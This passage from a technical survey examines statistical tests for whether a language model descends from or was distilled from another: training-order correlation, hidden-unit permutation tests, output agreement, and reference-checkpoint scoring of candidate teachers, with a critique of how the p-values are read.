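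These tests are meant to detect descent, meaning that the suspect's weights began as a copy of the owner's. A company that fine-tunes a rival's published model has made a descendant, even if it never trained on that model's answers. If the company instead starts from its own random weights and trains on the rival's answers, its model imitates the rival's but doesn't descend from it. A test can have a perfect false-positive guarantee for descent and still be useless for detecting imitation.

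### Training order

The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on the fact that language models retain recent training text better than older text. A descendant of the owner's model should therefore give slightly higher probability to passages that came late in the owner's training run. The test has four steps:

1. The owner samples $n$ passages from the training data and looks up the time $t_i$ at which each one came up in training.
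2. The owner measures the log-probability that the suspect gives each passage and subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated reference model. This removes much of the variation that arises because some passages are easier to predict than others.
3. The owner computes Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between these differences and the training times.
4. The owner randomly reassigns the training times among the passages $m$ times and recomputes the correlation each time, which gives $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m$.

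The p-value comes from the rank of $\rho$ among these reshuffled correlations, just as a watermark key's p-value can come from its rank among decoys. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the owner's training run. Because the owner's shuffle made every order equally likely, the real order and the reshuffled ones are exchangeable under the null, and the p-value is exact. This holds even if the suspect trained on the same passages, because an independent developer could not have known the owner's shuffled order.

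The owner can skip the reshuffling because, under the null, $\rho\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-\rho^2)}$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1 when the suspect is the owner's own model. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of 0.02 is 6.3 standard deviations above zero, so p is about $10^{-10}$. With a correlation of 0.001, the owner would need 40 million passages to get the same p-value.

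The guarantee fails if the owner didn't shuffle the training data. For example, if the owner trained on web pages from oldest to newest, an unrelated model trained mostly on recent pages would give higher probability to the later ones, and the test would wrongly flag it. The guarantee still holds for training in several phases if the owner shuffled within each phase and tests each phase separately.

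Like the guarantee for a watermark key, this guarantee holds on average, over all the training orders the owner might have drawn. But the owner can sample new passages for each suspect from a training set of billions, so one unlucky sample doesn't have to affect every innocent developer.

### Results on published models

The test distinguished the two independent Pythia models that an output-similarity measure had wrongly linked. Each had a p-value below $10^{-22}$ against its own training order, but the p-values against the other's order were 0.15 and 0.96. Another Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, appears to be mislabelled. It was published as trained on the de-duplicated collection, but it had a p-value of about $10^{-60}$ against the order of the original collection and showed no correlation with the order of the de-duplicated one.

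Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, another family of open research models. They report p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six, although their detailed tables contain seven exceptions. Four of the seven were small Pythia models, and three of these had become much worse at predicting the original training text. The researchers conclude that the developers of these models escaped detection only by making them significantly worse. This conclusion may be too strong, since a specialised model can predict general web text badly and still perform well on its own task.

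The signal survives a lot of further training. The order of the data from the first half of a 140,000-step Pythia run was still detectable at the end, with p around $10^{-66}$. The choice of reference model matters much more. With 20 million tokens of passages, a closely related but independent reference gave p-values near $10^{-19}$ for one Pythia model. A Llama reference gave 0.008, and using no reference gave 0.2. The owner of a commercial model may not have a reference this closely related unless it trained one itself.

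The test also works when only the model's generated text is available, but the results are weaker. Sampling one token after each of three million passages gave p = 0.00016 for an OLMo model, and sampling four per passage gave about $6\times10^{-7}$. If the service returns token probabilities, the researchers estimate that a test costs about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a small commercial model.

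### Testing text of unknown origin

In the "query setting" described so far, the owner can choose what to send to the suspect. Kuditipudi and colleagues also consider an "observational setting", where the owner has only some text, such as the posts of a social media account, and wants to know whether a descendant of its model generated the text.

One method counts short word sequences that the text shares with each batch of the owner's training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. This takes a lot of text. Even when the text came directly from the owner's model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million.

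The other method needs far less text but much more computing. The owner repeats the last part of training several times from a late checkpoint, with the data in a new order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. For tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values of 0.06 or more. These p-values are approximate, because exact ones would require many more retrained copies. In the tiny-model experiments, the method stopped working once the developer had fine-tuned the suspect model on about 1% as many documents as the owner used for pretraining.

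### Would the training order show up in a student?

All the derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested inherited the base model's weights, so their results show that the test detects descent. They did not test any student that started from its own random weights and trained only on the owner's generated text, so the results do not show whether the test also detects imitation.

In principle, the test could detect a student model trained on outputs from the owner's model. The null hypothesis is that the student is independent of the owner's training run, but the observational experiments show that generated text carries information about that run. The null therefore does not strictly hold for a student trained on such text, and rejecting it would be correct. In practice, detection depends on how much of that information reaches the student.

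The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 1,955 training examples that a teacher had memorised and a conventionally trained comparison model had not. The student had memorised only 18 of them (0.9%). But Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation students memorised more of the teacher's original data than models trained on it directly, by 3.4% on one measure and 57% on another. Those students learned from the teacher's translations of the original source sentences, whereas a rival copying a chatbot uses its own questions, so the 0.9% figure seems closer to that case.

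Neither study measured training order, but a rough calculation shows why the test would be difficult. The number of passages needed for a given p-value grows with the inverse square of the correlation. If a descendant has a correlation of 0.02 and a student keeps 1% of it, the owner needs 10,000 times as many passages, or a billion instead of 100,000. At 64 tokens each, that is 64 billion tokens, which is hardly realistic through a commercial interface. The 1% is only a guess, though, and needs to be tested by experiment.

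### Weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the random initial weights instead of the data order. The tester needs the weights of both models. The null hypothesis is that they started from independent random weights.

Much of a language model consists of layers with thousands of hidden units, each of which does a small calculation and passes on the result. The order of the units within such a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the function the model computes. Random initialization makes every order equally likely, and standard training methods treat all the units alike, so every order is still equally likely after training. The tester can therefore shuffle the units of the owner's finished model and get a copy that was just as likely to come out of the original training run.

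For a rank test, the tester makes $T$ control copies of the owner's model, each with its units shuffled, and ranks the original among them by how similar its weights are to the suspect's. Fine-tuning changes each unit only a little, so unit 17 of a descendant still resembles unit 17 of its parent, and the original matches the suspect better than any shuffled copy. If the suspect started from its own random weights, its unit 17 is no more related to the owner's unit 17 than to any other, and the original is equally likely to take any rank. The p-value is exact whatever data either model trained on. The proof also assumes nothing about how the developer trained the suspect, so a rejection is valid even if the owner doesn't trust that developer.

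With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. To get smaller p-values, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other, then use Spearman's correlation to test whether the pairs follow the original numbering. They combine the layers' p-values with Fisher's method. This is valid because the tester could shuffle each layer separately, which makes the p-values independent.

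The tests covered 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, in most tests around $10^{-308}$, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Comparing output probabilities was much less reliable. On that measure, Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

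One check for false positives used two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset with the same method, differing only in their random initial weights and data order. At four points during training, the two layer-based tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82. Sharing training data therefore didn't trigger the tests, as expected from the proof.

A developer can easily defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. A more robust version by Zhu and colleagues pairs the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had used to build a smaller Llama 3.2 model. Its output is not a proven p-value, though it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

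### Why the weights test cannot detect imitation

Zhu and colleagues count two models with different random starting weights as independent, even if one was distilled from the other's outputs. A distilled model that started from its own random weights therefore falls under the null hypothesis, and the test is not supposed to flag it.

The reason is that the owner's text contains no information about the order of the hidden units. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $\pi$ shuffles the units, then

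$$f(x;\pi(\theta))=f(x;\theta).$$

Every shuffled copy would have given the rival the same answers with the same probabilities, so the student's weights can match the original more closely than the copies only by luck, however many answers the student trained on. The p-value is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at the 1% level the test flags 1% of such students, the same share as for models that never saw the owner's text.

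Thakur and Khoury (2026) found a similar result with a related score in *Training Leaves Traces*. Their score compares products of weight matrices after removing a component that independently trained models also share, and a score of 1 means identical. They tested it on small language models trained on children's stories. Descendants scored at least 0.855, even after the researchers had set 70% of the weights to zero. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.003, and three students distilled from fresh weights averaged 0.002. Distillation had raised the students' agreement with their teachers on the most likely next token by 1.4 percentage points, so they had learned something from their teachers without their weights becoming more similar.

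The weights test can still help in a distillation dispute. It can show that two models are similar because they share a base model, one of the innocent explanations that a test of imitation has to rule out.

### Similar answers

The remaining test needs no weights or training records. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ short random prompts to the suspect and to a candidate parent, and record only the most likely next token from each. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. The similarity $\mu$ is the share of prompts on which the two models' tokens match.

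Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs a baseline. The tester computes the similarity $\mu_i$ between the suspect and each of several control models in the same way. These controls should be comparable with the candidate but unrelated to the suspect. The tester declares the suspect a derivative only if $\mu$ is significantly higher than every $\mu_i$ in z-tests with a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

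On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, this gave a precision (the share of flagged models that are derivatives) of 90% to 95% and a recall (another name for power) of 80% to 90%. In the larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so precision would be lower in a group where most models were not derivatives.

The null hypothesis here is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with the closest control, which is a much narrower claim than "the suspect is not a derivative". Only the choice of prompts is random, so a small p-value shows that the extra agreement would probably persist with other prompts of the same kind, but not what caused it.

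Suppose an innocent suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of all possible prompts and with the closest control on 47%, because the suspect and the candidate trained on similar data. The expected p-value is about 0.09 with 1,000 prompts, 0.01 with 3,000 and $10^{-13}$ with 30,000. More prompts make a false accusation more likely, because the null hypothesis is false even though the suspect is innocent.

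Nikolić and colleagues found the same pattern. When they increased the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000, recall on the larger benchmark rose from 56% to 77%, but precision fell from 95% to 92%. They explain that with larger samples, the test starts to detect similarities unrelated to derivation.

### How the baseline drives the error rate

If the tested model and the candidate are both medical models and all the controls are general chatbots, the shared subject alone can push $\mu$ above every $\mu_i$. Conversely, if one of the controls secretly descends from the candidate, the baseline is too high and the test misses real derivatives.

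Nikolić and colleagues measured this using random subsets of their controls. With only four controls, precision was 55% on the smaller benchmark, which consists of general-purpose models, and below 10% on the larger one, which includes specialised medical and coding models. The nominal significance level was 5% throughout. They acknowledge that they can't derive a bound on the errors a bad baseline causes and can only measure them.

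The false link between the two Pythia models also came from this kind of comparison, using ten controls from the smaller benchmark. None of the ten was trained on the same data as the Pythia models, so the controls could not show how similar two independent models can be when they share training data.

Later studies show that the measured error rate depends on the set-up. *Witness Overlap* (2026) ran the test on 176 models and found 146 of 160 true pairs, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. The pairs reuse the same models, so they are far from 2,400 independent trials. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured how often a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 98.8% when all the models received the prompts as plain text. It fell to 55.6% when each model received them in its recommended format, which for chatbots includes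 extra text around the user's message. A customer of a commercial chatbot usually can't remove that text.

Unlike the weights test, this one could in principle detect imitation, because training on a teacher model's answers can make a student agree with the teacher more often. But the researchers designed and evaluated it for models made by fine-tuning and similar customisation, so the published precision and recall don't apply to students that share no weights with the teacher.

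### A worked example

Suppose company B trains a model from its own random weights on a web crawl, then fine-tunes it on 200,000 answers from company A's chatbot. Company A didn't watermark those answers, but it has kept its model's weights and a record of its training order. A court gives A's expert access to B's weights, and the two models happen to have the same architecture.

The weights test will return an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, such as 0.43. This result supports B against a claim that it copied A's weights, but doesn't show whether B trained on A's answers.

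The training-order test will probably also return an unremarkable p-value. A small p-value is possible because A's training run influenced B's model indirectly, through the answers, but nobody has shown that this influence is strong enough to measure.

The similar-answers test could succeed or fail, depending on the number of prompts. The estimates below assume that the answers raised B's agreement with A's model by 1.4 percentage points, as in the small distillation experiment, and that A's model and the closest control would otherwise have agreed with B's model equally often, on about half of the prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the difference is only about one standard error, and the test will usually miss it. With 30,000 prompts, it is 3.4 standard errors, which gives p = 0.0003. However, B's web crawl could produce an equally large difference if it overlapped more with A's training data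 than with the control's.

The table compares this case with two others in which B never used A's answers.

| History of B's model | Weights | Training order | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own random weights, trained on A's answers | Rejects only by chance | Probably no rejection, but untested | Depends on prompts and controls |
| Own random weights, trained on much the same web pages as A's model | Rejects only by chance | Rejects only by chance | Depends on prompts and controls |
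| Fine-tuned from A's published weights | Rejects | Usually rejects | Usually rejects |

The weights and training-order tests clearly separate the last row from the others. A needs to tell the first row from the second, and none of the three tests does that reliably.

In practice, B would more likely start from a third company's published model. DeepSeek did this when it trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A weights test would link the resulting models to Qwen or Llama but not to R1.

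To isolate the effect of A's answers, the expert needs a control model with the same base model and much the same training data as B's model, but not trained on A's answers. Unrelated public models don't meet these conditions, but an earlier checkpoint of B's model might.

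## Comparing a suspect with its own earlier checkpoint: reference-based detection

An earlier checkpoint of a suspect model has the same base weights and much of the same training data. If the suspect resembles a teacher only for those reasons, the checkpoint should resemble that teacher about as closely. Rawat and colleagues used this idea to build a detection method that needs neither a watermark nor a record of the outputs the suspect's developer collected. The tester puts the same questions to several candidate teachers, then measures how much better the suspect predicts each candidate's answers than the earlier checkpoint does. The candidate whose answers show the largest improvement is the most likely teacher.

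The tester needs token probabilities from the suspect and from its earlier checkpoint, known as the reference checkpoint. Anyone can get these if the developer has published both models. Otherwise, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or a court order. The tester needs only text from the candidate teachers, so these can include closed commercial models.

Comparing a suspect with its earlier checkpoint cancels only what the two have in common, so it can't rule out that the suspect was exposed to another model's outputs indirectly, through a web crawl that the developer added after that checkpoint.

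### The score

Let $T_k(x)$ be the answer of candidate $k$ to prompt $x$, and $L$ its length in tokens. With $S$ for the suspect and $R$ for the reference checkpoint, the score is

$$f_k(x)=\frac1L\Big[\log p_S\big(T_k(x)\mid x\big)-\log p_R\big(T_k(x)\mid x\big)\Big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the first term for the answers a student trains on. It also raises that term for the teacher's answers to new questions, because the student has picked up habits of wording and layout that the teacher repeats. The tester averages $f_k$ over all the prompts and ranks the candidates by average. The margin $\delta$ is the difference between the two highest averages.

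The table gives invented averages for a student of gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The middle columns are log-probabilities per token.

| Candidate | Suspect | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.90 | −1.40 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-3-8B | −0.55 | −0.75 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.30 | −0.32 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.45 | −0.46 | +0.01 |

Training raised the typical probability of a gpt-oss-120B token from 25% to 41%, the largest improvement in the table. The margin over Qwen-3-8B is 0.30.

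Llama's text is easy to predict even for the reference checkpoint, which gives its tokens a typical probability of 73%. The suspect gives them 74%, so a tester who looked only at the suspect's probabilities would choose Llama.

Researchers ran into this problem when testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) argues that raw scores cannot reliably separate easy text the model never saw from hard text it trained on. It proposes scoring the same text with other models trained on similar data and comparing the results. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) makes the same criticism of using a single cut-off for all texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test also subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities for this reason.

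In the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, raw likelihood identified the right teacher out of four for only 2 of 19 students, where random guessing would average about five. With programming questions it was right for seven, but always answering "Llama" would have done equally well, because seven of the students had Llama as their teacher.

### Identifying the teachers of 19 students

For their controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four base models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters), three teachers (gpt-oss-120B, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B) and two question collections (OpenMathInstruct and s1). Each student was trained on about 1,000 answers. They kept the 19 students that had become better at mathematics than their base models. The candidate teachers also included Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students.

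Each student's base model served as the reference checkpoint. To make the test more realistic, the tester used questions from the collection that the student had not trained on. All answers were cut off at 2,048 tokens so that length alone couldn't identify the teacher.

The method chose the right teacher for all 19 students, whether the test questions were about mathematics or programming. The alternatives, which included word overlap, similarity in meaning and answer length, each got at most 9 of the 19 right with questions from the other mathematics collection.

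The signal also appears very early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter student after every weight update, which came once per 16 training examples. For all three teachers, the method identified the right one after two updates, or 32 examples. The first update had a learning rate close to zero, so one small update was enough.

This sensitivity depends on a near-perfect reference. The two models differed only by that update, so even a tiny shift towards the teacher was detectable. In a real investigation, the developer has usually made many other changes between the two checkpoints, and training on the teacher's answers may account for only a small part of the difference.

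The reference also has to resemble the suspect as it was before training on the teacher's answers. For students of gpt-oss-120B that started from an instruction-tuned Llama model (one already trained to follow requests), the method worked with either of two instruction-tuned references but never chose the right teacher with references that had no instruction tuning. It also fails if the supposed early checkpoint had already trained on the teacher's answers.

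### When the rival uses its own prompts

A rival can instruct the teacher to format its answers in a particular way, and the tester usually won't know those instructions. Rawat and colleagues simulated this with a detailed template that is known to change Llama's style. Without instructions, Llama-3.3-70B wrote headings like "Step 1" in all 200 of the answers they checked, about seven times per answer. A student trained on answers written under the template doesn't learn to write these headings, so Llama's ordinary answers no longer resemble the student's training data.

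The method then identified the teacher of only two out of four students. The researchers next showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers before asking the test question, so that it would imitate the student's style, and the method got three out of four right. The improvement is uncertain with so few students, but the drop from perfect accuracy suggests that much of the signal is formatting and style, which a rival can easily change.

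### Public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models whose teacher is documented. Six are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and an academic team trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers to the s1 questions. The pool of candidate teachers grew to ten, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and three versions of Claude. The method ranked R1 first for all seven models with both question collections.

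This is better evidence than the controlled trials, because the researchers had no influence on how the developers trained these models and did not know the prompts DeepSeek had used. However, one of the fourteen results is less impressive than it looks, because the training data of s1.1-32B contained every s1 question used in the test, each with an answer from R1, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*.

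The method's success seems to come mostly from the reference comparison rather than from likelihood. A simple measure of word overlap identified R1 for about a third of the models when used alone, and for all of them when the tester measured how much the overlap had increased since the reference checkpoint.

When the tester hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method identified R1 as the teacher for none of the seven models. R1 won 0.5% of the individual comparisons, while random guessing would give 10%. Its final answers average 225 to 284 words, while the full text with reasoning runs to thousands. A result so far below chance means that other candidates won consistently, probably those whose reasoning the tester could still see. Hiding the true teacher's reasoning can therefore lead the method to identify the wrong teacher with confidence.

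Rawat and colleagues may be slightly too pessimistic in seeing this as an important limitation for closed models that show only answers or summaries. A rival who distills such a model normally sees only the answers too, so the student trains on the same kind of text that the tester scores. The method easily detected students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace. The failure matters most when the student learned from text the tester can't get, for example because the teacher's owner stopped showing the reasoning after the rival collected it.

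The test can also fail depending on the subject of the questions. Jang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, repeated it on two of DeepSeek's distilled models with the correct references. With mathematics questions, the test identified R1 as the teacher of both models. With conversational questions, it identified R1 as the teacher of neither model using one collection and of only one model using another.

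### Testing a teacher named in advance

Ranking the candidates always puts one of them first, even if the suspect never trained on any of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore add two statistical tests, each for a different question.

The simpler test requires the tester to name a teacher before seeing the results. It counts the prompts on which that teacher has the highest score of all $K$ candidates. The null hypothesis is that the named teacher scores highest on each prompt with probability $1/K$, as if the candidates were ranked at random. The p-value is the binomial probability of at least the observed count in $N$ prompts, as in the radioactivity test but with $1/K$ in place of the green share $\gamma$. The p-value needs no correction for choosing among candidates, because the tester chose beforehand.

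For the 19 controlled students, the p-values ranged from $3.5\times10^{-71}$ to $3.9\times10^{-121}$. With three rivals, the first corresponds to the teacher winning 170 of 200 prompts and the second to it winning all 200, since $0.25^{200}\approx3.9\times10^{-121}$. For the seven public models, the p-values ranged from $3.4\times10^{-138}$ to $10^{-200}$. With ten candidates, $10^{-200}$ also corresponds to winning all 200 prompts.

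### Testing for any teacher in the pool

An investigator who has no particular teacher in mind needs a test that can also conclude "none of these". The margin test compares the two leading candidates, $a$ and $b$. For each prompt, the tester computes the difference $d_i=f_a(x_i)-f_b(x_i)$. The average of these differences is the margin $\delta$, and $s$ is their standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that the true average margin, over all prompts of this kind, is no larger than a threshold $\tau$. If the differences look roughly normal, the tester uses a one-sided t-test with

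$$t=\frac{\delta-\tau}{s/\sqrt N},$$

and otherwise a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and doesn't assume a normal distribution. Because the data chose the leading candidate, the tester applies a Bonferroni correction, $p^*=\min\{1,(K-1)\,p\}$. The method reports distillation only if $p^*<0.05$ on both question collections and both point to the same teacher.

To set the threshold $\tau$, the tester takes models whose teacher is known, measures their margins with the true teacher in the pool and again with it removed, and picks the value that best separates the two groups. Each of the 19 controlled students was tested on two question collections, with and without its teacher in the pool, which gives 76 cases. The best threshold, 0.067, classified 65 of them correctly. On the seven public models, the same threshold classified 15 of 28 cases correctly, which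 is about chance level.

The invented student above shows why the choice of threshold matters. With 200 prompts, $s=0.4$ and $\tau=0.067$, its margin of 0.30 gives $t\approx8.2$, which clearly identifies gpt-oss-120B as the teacher. Suppose instead that gpt-oss-120B isn't in the pool. Qwen-3-8B then ranks first, because learning to reason like one reasoning model has made the student better at predicting another. Qwen-3-8B's margin over Llama is 0.18, so $t\approx4.0$ and $p^*\approx0.0001$. The test therefore identifies Qwen-3-8B as the teacher, although the student wasn't trained on its outputs. Requiring two question collections to agree doesn't help, since Qwen-3-8B will probably rank first on both.

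### Students of an unfamiliar teacher

To see how often this happens, Rawat and colleagues fitted the threshold on some students and tested it on others. In one version, they held out all students built on one base model, so the calibration data still contained other students of the same teachers. In the other, they held out every student of one teacher. A false call means the test picked a substitute after the researchers had removed the true teacher from the pool.

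| True teacher | Students detected | False calls, teacher seen in calibration | False calls, teacher not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Rawat and colleagues suggest that the size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Llama leaves such a faint trace that its students rarely clear any useful threshold. The reasoning models leave a strong trace, and students of gpt-oss-120B show a sizeable margin even with their teacher removed. If the calibration data contains no students of gpt-oss-120B, the fitted threshold can be too low to exclude them. Rawat and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because they had only three teachers.

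Sampling error is large for both results. With no false calls in 19 trials, the true rate could still be almost 15%. A result of five in 19 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 51%. Since the 19 students share four base models and three teachers, these ranges are too narrow.

Jang and colleagues trained their own 19 students to the same design and ran the published test on them. It detected 11, with three false calls when the teacher was represented in the calibration data and ten when it was not. For another 19 students trained on conversation data, the test detected 13, with five false calls when the teacher was represented and twelve when it was not. Jang and colleagues have an interest in showing that a competing test does badly, but they used its published evaluation code and found the same pattern as the original study. The test is much less reliable when the teacher is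 not represented in the calibration data, and its error rate is probably not zero even when the teacher is represented.

Calibration worked better on the public models. Rawat and colleagues held out each of the seven models in turn, refitted the threshold on the other six, and tested the held-out model. The test detected six of the seven, with $p^*$ between $1.2\times10^{-26}$ and 0.008. After they removed R1 from the pool, the test made no false calls, though the lowest $p^*$ for a wrong teacher was 0.078, not far above the limit. The test missed s1.1-32B. That model's margin was very large on the s1 questions, all of which it had trained on, but its margin of 0.105 on the OpenMathInstruct questions was below the fitted threshold of 0.176.

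All seven models have the same teacher, so this trial doesn't test an unfamiliar one. An owner who suspects a rival could partly address this by distilling its own model into several public base models and calibrating on the resulting models.

The trials also leave out the most important kind of innocent model, one that its developer trained further on human-written text or on its own reasoning, without using another model's answers. Every "negative" case is a real student whose teacher the researchers took out of the pool. A model trained without another model's answers might show no clear margin, which would make the test safer than the table suggests. But reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length also makes it better at predicting long reasoning, so a candidate that publishes its reasoning could lead by a wide margin. The trials don't measure how often that would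 happen.

### What a p-value of $10^{-121}$ measures

A p-value as small as $10^{-121}$ mainly reflects the number of prompts and is not conclusive proof. With $K$ candidates and $N$ prompts, the smallest possible p-value is $K^{-N}$. Another 200 prompts would lower the same perfect student's p-value from $10^{-121}$ to about $10^{-241}$ without adding any information about how innocent models behave.

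The null hypothesis is also very easy to reject. It holds only if the named teacher is exactly as likely as any other candidate to win a prompt, and there is no reason to expect that even of a clean model. Anything the developer did after the reference checkpoint will move the suspect closer to some candidates than to others. Suppose that R1 wins 40 of 200 prompts against nine other candidates, when chance predicts 20. R1 loses on four fifths of the prompts, yet $p\approx0.00002$. The test correctly rejects random ranking, but a clean model could produce the same result.

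The margin test has a more sensible null hypothesis, since it allows for some margin without distillation. But its p-value is evidence only about whether this suspect's average margin exceeds $\tau$ on prompts of this kind. If $\tau$ is too low, more prompts make a false accusation more likely, as in the similar-answers test. In Jang and colleagues' trials, the smallest $p^*$ values for a wrong teacher on a single question collection ranged from about $4\times10^{-60}$ to $10^{-82}$.

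Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying mistake in their paper on proving what a model trained on. The false-positive rate is the probability that a test flags an innocent model, taken over the innocent models a developer might have trained. A tester with a single model can vary only the texts, so the estimate can be completely wrong. In the paper's example, half of all innocent models happen to predict one disputed text perfectly, and none predicts any other unseen text well. A tester who checks one such model on thousands of other texts finds no false alarms and concludes that the error rate is zero, when it is 50% for the disputed text.

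A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose that innocent suspects have average margins that vary around some typical value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, because their developers trained them differently. Measuring one suspect's margin on $N$ prompts adds sampling noise of $s/\sqrt N$. To find out how unusual a margin is for an innocent model, the tester should compare it with a total spread of

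$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\frac{s^2}{N}}.$$

The tests by Rawat and colleagues use only the second term, the prompt noise. Suppose a suspect's margin is 0.10 above $\mu$, with $s=0.2$, $N=200$ and $\sigma=0.05$. The prompt noise alone is 0.014, so the excess is about seven standard deviations and $p\approx10^{-12}$. With the spread between models, $\sigma$, included, the excess is 1.9 standard deviations and $p\approx0.03$. More prompts shrink only the second term, so in this example the p-value cannot fall below about 0.02.

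Estimating $\sigma$ takes many innocent models. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* ranks the suspect against control models, and with 50 controls its p-value can't go below 0.02, however many prompts the tester uses. That looks like far weaker evidence than a p-value of $10^{-121}$, but it accounts for variation between models, which is the right kind to test against.

The method still identified the correct teacher for all 26 models with a known teacher, and that result doesn't depend on any p-value. But it chooses among candidates on the assumption that one of them is the teacher, and anyone making an accusation has to establish that first.

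### The o1 character signal

Rawat and colleagues also describe a test aimed only at OpenAI's o1 and o3, which shows the difference between the two kinds of variation in real data. The test uses special characters such as the bullet "•". Computers can store such a character directly, as Unicode, or as a six-character ASCII code, which for the bullet is `\u2022`. The two forms mean the same thing, but a language model processes them as different tokens.

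The tester takes o1's answers and writes each of them in both ways. A student of o1 trained on the original characters, so it should have improved more on the Unicode version. Let $\bar{\mathcal L}$ be the average loss per token under the suspect minus the loss under the reference checkpoint (the loss is the negative log-probability). The test statistic is

$$\Delta=\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{ASCII}}-\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{Unicode}},$$

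and the null hypothesis is that its true average is zero or less.

The researchers trained four students on o1's answers to 1,000 questions from the s1 collection. OpenAI provides only a summary of o1's reasoning, so each training text contained that summary and the final answer. They then gave 100 questions from the other collection to the students and to nine Llama and Gemma models from Meta and Google that they didn't expect to have been trained on o1's outputs.

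| Model | $\Delta$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four students of o1 | +0.057 to +0.073 | below $10^{-15}$ |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | +0.037 | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gemma-3-27B, base version | +0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | +0.007 | 0.027 |
| Five other controls | −0.008 to +0.002 | 0.28 or more |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | −0.073 | 1.00 |

All four students gave significant results, but so did three of the nine controls at the usual 5% level. One of those controls, Gemma-3-12B, had a p-value of $5\times10^{-11}$. Anyone who read that as the probability of a false accusation would have concluded that Google almost certainly trained the model on o1's answers.

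Ordinary explanations could account for the gap. The reference for Gemma-3-12B was a model from the previous Gemma generation, so $\Delta$ reflects every change Google made between the two, including any that affected how the model handles special characters. The students differ from their references only by the training on o1's answers. Gemma-3-12B may also have been trained on some of o1's text from the web.

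Rawat and colleagues reply that significance is a weak criterion here and that the size of $\Delta$ matters instead. The smallest $\Delta$ among the students, 0.0573, is more than 50% larger than the largest among the controls. The students' 95% confidence intervals also all lie above those of the controls, but only narrowly. The lowest student interval begins at 0.048, and the interval for Gemma-3-12B, a control, ends at 0.047.

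This reply is reasonable, and it supports the claim that training on o1 raises $\Delta$. If the students were no different from the controls, all four would rank above all nine with probability 1/715. But the separation is much weaker evidence against a single suspect, because a model that ranks above all nine controls has a rank p-value of 1/10. Assuming that innocent models follow a normal distribution gives a lower p-value. The nine controls have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.029, and a t-test using this spread gives the four students p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 instead of less than $10^{-15}$.

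Those figures depend heavily on Gemma-2-9B, whose gap is as large as the strongest student's but in the opposite direction. Excluding it lowers the p-values to between 0.001 and 0.005, but there is no good reason to do so. Gemma-2-9B shows that an ordinary change of model generation can shift $\Delta$ as much as training on o1 does.

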